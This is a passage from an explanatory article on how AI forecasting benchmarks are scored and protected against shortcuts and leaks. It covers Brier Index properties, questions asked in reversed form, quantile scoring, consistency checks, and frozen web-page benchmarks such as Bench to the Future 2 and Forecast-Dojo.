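The adjustment for market questions has a different bias, which favors forecasters who get harder questions. Dominus found that when the market's squared error is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's error is only about 0.067 higher, but the formula still subtracts the full 0.10. The bias is smaller among strong forecasters. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would change their result by only 0.0006, compared with their lead of 0.0173 over the market.

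Good Judgment objects that the templated questions were new to the superforecasters in 2024, whereas AI developers can now study the templates and the data behind them. No adjustment of this kind can answer that objection. If a developer tunes a system to those templates, ForecastBench counts the improvement as skill. New templates would help, and the institute announced in July 2026 that it would update these questions in the autumn.

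Researchers can also adjust for the timing of each forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts that other people made just before it. Someone who joins in the last week then gets little credit for knowing what everyone else knows by then, and someone who copies the median gets zero. A forecaster can still gain by reacting first to news, which may be a skill worth rewarding.

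An average score can still hide the fact that a system does well only on easy questions, so Chen and colleagues also report results by difficulty. They average all systems' forecasts for each question and call the question hard if the average spreads the probability widely over the possible answers. They never use the outcome to sort the questions, so they avoid the problem of judging forecasters only on disasters that happened.

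### What the Brier Index changes

ForecastBench publishes its results on the Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, times 100. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't would score 70.6. The score isn't the percentage of correct answers, since a forecaster who gave 51% and 49% instead would be on the right side of 50% every time and score 51.

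On 5 March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew their claim that the index is strictly proper. If there are only one or two questions, each about an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster gets the best expected index by saying 100%. With ten independent questions, they calculate that her best forecast is already very close to 70%.

The mistake doesn't affect ForecastBench's rankings, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the system with the lowest average Brier score has the highest index. If it took the square root of each question's score before averaging, it would rank systems by the average distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts.

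The index does change how large a difference looks. On market questions in April, superforecasters scored 80.3 and the best AI scored 75.8. Good Judgment translates these into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI's error was about 50% larger. Switching to the index also moved the projected date for AI to match superforecasters from March to May 2027, using the same data, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

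None of this makes shortcuts less rewarding. The index gives a score of 50 to the weakest reference, a forecaster who always says 50%. In the earlier example with 27 "yes" answers in 100, the person who said 27% to everything would score 55.6, and the skilled forecaster would score 61.9. A reader who sees only the 55.6 might mistake it for modest skill.

### Asking each question both ways

An organiser can remove the reward for leaning to "no" by asking each question twice, once in the usual form and once with the meaning reversed. If a forecaster gives the same probability p to both, exactly one of them resolves "yes", and her average Brier score is:

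0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

If a benchmark asks each question along with its negation, a forecaster who always gives the same probability can't get an average Brier score better than 0.25. Always saying 27% scores 0.303, and always saying 0% scores 0.50. The organiser should ask the two versions in separate sessions, because a system that sees both together can make its answers add up to 100% without changing how it normally answers.

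Asking the opposite of each question can also show how much a forecaster depends on wording. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model to remove contradictions from GPT-5.1's forecasts, the Brier score improved by 9.3% on the original questions and by 20% on their opposites. If the revised forecasts for each pair added up to almost exactly 100%, both sets must have scored about 0.138. GPT-5.1's own forecasts would then have scored about 0.17 on the opposites, worse than the 0.152 on the originals, even though both sets asked about the same events.

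Pairing doesn't stop forecasters from gaining by predicting the status quo or copying a market price, because they can reverse either forecast when the question is reversed. The organiser still needs to score them against a reference that makes the same forecast.

### Questions without a "yes" or a "no"

A forecaster can't answer "no" to an open-ended question. She has to name the next prime minister, for example, instead of judging whether a particular candidate will get the job. She can still name the incumbent or the favorite without much thought, and the question's wording can still reveal that a change is coming. A benchmark of this kind therefore needs a reference forecast that always names the incumbent, or the front-runner if the incumbent is leaving.

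When a question is about a number, an organiser can ask for quantiles. One of ForecastBench's questions from 2025 is whether the Philippines will have more riots over 30 days than its recent average. A quantile version could ask for the numbers of riots that have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being exceeded. The organiser then doesn't have to choose a threshold, so they can't set one so high that the answer is nearly always "no".

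A scoring rule called the pinball loss rewards honest answers to such questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 as the number of riots that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. If there are 30 riots, she loses 0.1 times the difference, or 1 point. If there are 50, she loses 0.9 times the difference, or 9 points. Since the penalty for being too low is nine times the penalty for being too high by the same amount, her expected loss is lowest when she gives the number she thinks has a 10% chance of being exceeded.

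Losses measured in riots can't be averaged with losses measured in dollars, so Chen and colleagues divide a system's loss by the typical loss of all systems on the same question and take the natural logarithm. A system with half the typical loss gets −0.69, whatever the units.

Predicting the status quo remains a strong shortcut for numerical questions. A program can take the latest value, add the usual spread of past changes and produce respectable quantiles for almost any data series without knowing what the series measures. If the series moves randomly, this may be the best possible forecast. The program's score is therefore a natural zero point for scoring other forecasters.

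Yes/no questions are still the norm. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that ForecastBench would add quantile questions in the autumn. Good Judgment considers the yes/no format one of the benchmark's main limitations, because most of its clients need a distribution over several outcomes or a range of numbers.

### Checking whether forecasts contradict each other

The methods so far need outcomes, but a researcher can look for contradictions as soon as the forecasts arrive. Paleka and colleagues used ten consistency checks on related questions. For example, a forecaster should give the same probability to two phrasings of one question. The probability of A times the probability of B given A should also equal the probability of both.

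They measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If she gives an event f and its opposite g, the profit is:

−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

This is zero when f and g add up to 100%. For 50% and 60% it is about 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1% it is about 0.057. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but a trader can make more from the error when the probabilities are near the extremes.

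Among the 2024 models tested, the more consistent ones also tended to forecast better. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, results on the conditional probability check had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores, and results on the simple check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60. On questions made from news articles, the correlation for the check on opposites was −0.36, meaning that models that did better on it tended to forecast worse. Some of the agreement is expected, because stronger models do better at most things. Even error rates on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with Brier scores on the two sets of forecasting questions.

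A forecaster can pass many of these checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that always saying 50% passes three of them, including the checks on opposites and on rephrased questions. Working through the rest shows that it passes seven of the ten. It fails the check on conditional probabilities because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. Always saying 0% passes that check, since zero times zero is zero, and every other check except the one on opposites. Organisers therefore need several kinds of check, and even a full set can't catch someone who copies a market whose prices are consistent.

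Consistency is also a risky target. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and then adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Yuan and colleagues' more recent method improved accuracy in all three of its training runs, but it also penalized inaccurate forecasts directly, so the gain doesn't show that consistency alone is enough.

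Consistency checks are most useful for events too distant for ordinary scoring. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and turned them into 3,000 checks. These can reveal inconsistent forecasts years before the outcomes are known, though passing them doesn't show that a forecaster is right.

### Waiting for the future or replaying the past

A live evaluation is the surest protection against leaked answers, but the results arrive slowly and the differences between forecasters may be too small to distinguish from luck. In Metaculus' tournament of summer 2026, the professionals' lead of 0.26 points over the bots had a p-value of 0.935, according to Wilson. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. A developer who changes a bot's instructions also can't repeat the season to see whether the old version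 would have done better on the same questions.

A frozen collection of web pages makes such a comparison possible. Researchers save the pages when a question is asked and later let AI systems search only those pages. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bench to the Future 2, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. Each has about 10,100 saved pages on average. The questions were filtered from the 1,499 AI-written questions in earlier sections. Because AI wrote them before the outcomes, they don't have the hindsight problem of questions made from old news.

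Liptay and colleagues gave four AI agents the same short instructions and let them do their own research. The last column is calculated here from the parts of the Brier score, which imply that always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.20:

| Agent | Brier score (lower is better) | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 34% |
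| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 18% |

Grok, which answered only 1,300 of the questions, was the best calibrated but the least accurate. A benchmark that rewarded calibration alone would have ranked it first.

Frozen pages also let researchers test a model's judgment separately from its research. When every model received the same prepared summaries and couldn't search, Opus's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, while Gemini's barely changed, at 0.141. Much of Opus's lead seems to have come from finding better evidence.

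The saved records show where a model relied on a rule of thumb instead of thinking the question through. One question was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-delayed bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. Opus gave it 30%, mainly because the house had repeatedly scheduled the vote without holding it. A stronger system that Liptay and colleagues built gave it 70%, because Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit and its government would want an achievement to present there. The bill passed 12 days before the summit. Opus had run 17 searches about the bill's number and status, none of which mentioned the summit or the climate.

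Neither always expecting delay nor always expecting action would have been the right lesson. After reading a union leader's threats, Opus gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university lecturers would begin a new strike of at least a week, while the stronger system gave 30%. The union and the government reached an agreement instead.

Human experts reviewed 130 of Opus' worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. This review was poorly suited to finding shortcuts, because a successful shortcut produces good scores. Liptay and colleagues concede that they didn't look for forecasts that were right for the wrong reason. A reviewer could find some by reading a random sample of the best forecasts with the outcomes hidden.

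Frozen pages can't keep outcomes out of a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use information about these questions that nobody had in October. Newer models therefore have to be tested on newer collections. FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, has since built a third edition with 1,907 questions, 392 of which have numerical answers.

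FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts the cost of one run through the new edition at about $2,000, or more than $6,000 with the newest models at their highest settings. The result is available within hours. When FutureSearch compares two systems question by question, it can measure a difference of 0.010 in the average score to within about 0.003. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

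A team that tests hundreds of changes on the same questions will also keep some that helped only by luck. FutureSearch acknowledges this and treats live tournaments as the final test. When it published the article, its bot ranked first among 163 in Metaculus' summer tournament. The company sells its forecasts, so it has a reason to present its methods favorably, but it didn't control the tournament's questions or scoring.

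In Forecast-Dojo, the collection of Polymarket events whose training results appear in the previous section, an agent returns to each event on several dates. Its protection against leaks depends on 18.8 million news articles being dated correctly, so Ye and colleagues also screen the events for leaked outcomes.

Of 12 models tested on 230 events, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a Brier score of 0.546 on a scale where 0 is best and 2 is worst. The market scored 0.498, and giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. If scores were rescaled so that matching the market earned zero, all 12 models would score below zero.

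Ye and colleagues also ran the models without any news, which gives a rough idea of how well a forecaster can score from the question and its general knowledge alone. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.650 this way and 0.554 with research but no notes from earlier dates. So more than half of its improvement over equal probabilities came without reading any articles. That part could reflect sound knowledge of politics and sport, or patterns in Polymarket's questions.

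The rest is easier to attribute to evidence. With research, the models' average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while without research it stayed near 0.769. From one date to the next, the score improved by 0.071 when there was a lot of new evidence and by only 0.007 when there was little. Merely lowering probabilities as the deadline approached would not produce that pattern.

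Repeated research is expensive, however. GPT-5.5 cost $5.85 per forecast, compared with $0.14 to $0.55 for the agents on Bench to the Future 2. Letting it keep notes from one date to the next reduced that to $3.90. The notes lowered the cost for all five commercial models, but they worsened the Brier scores of six of the 12 models and improved those of the other six.
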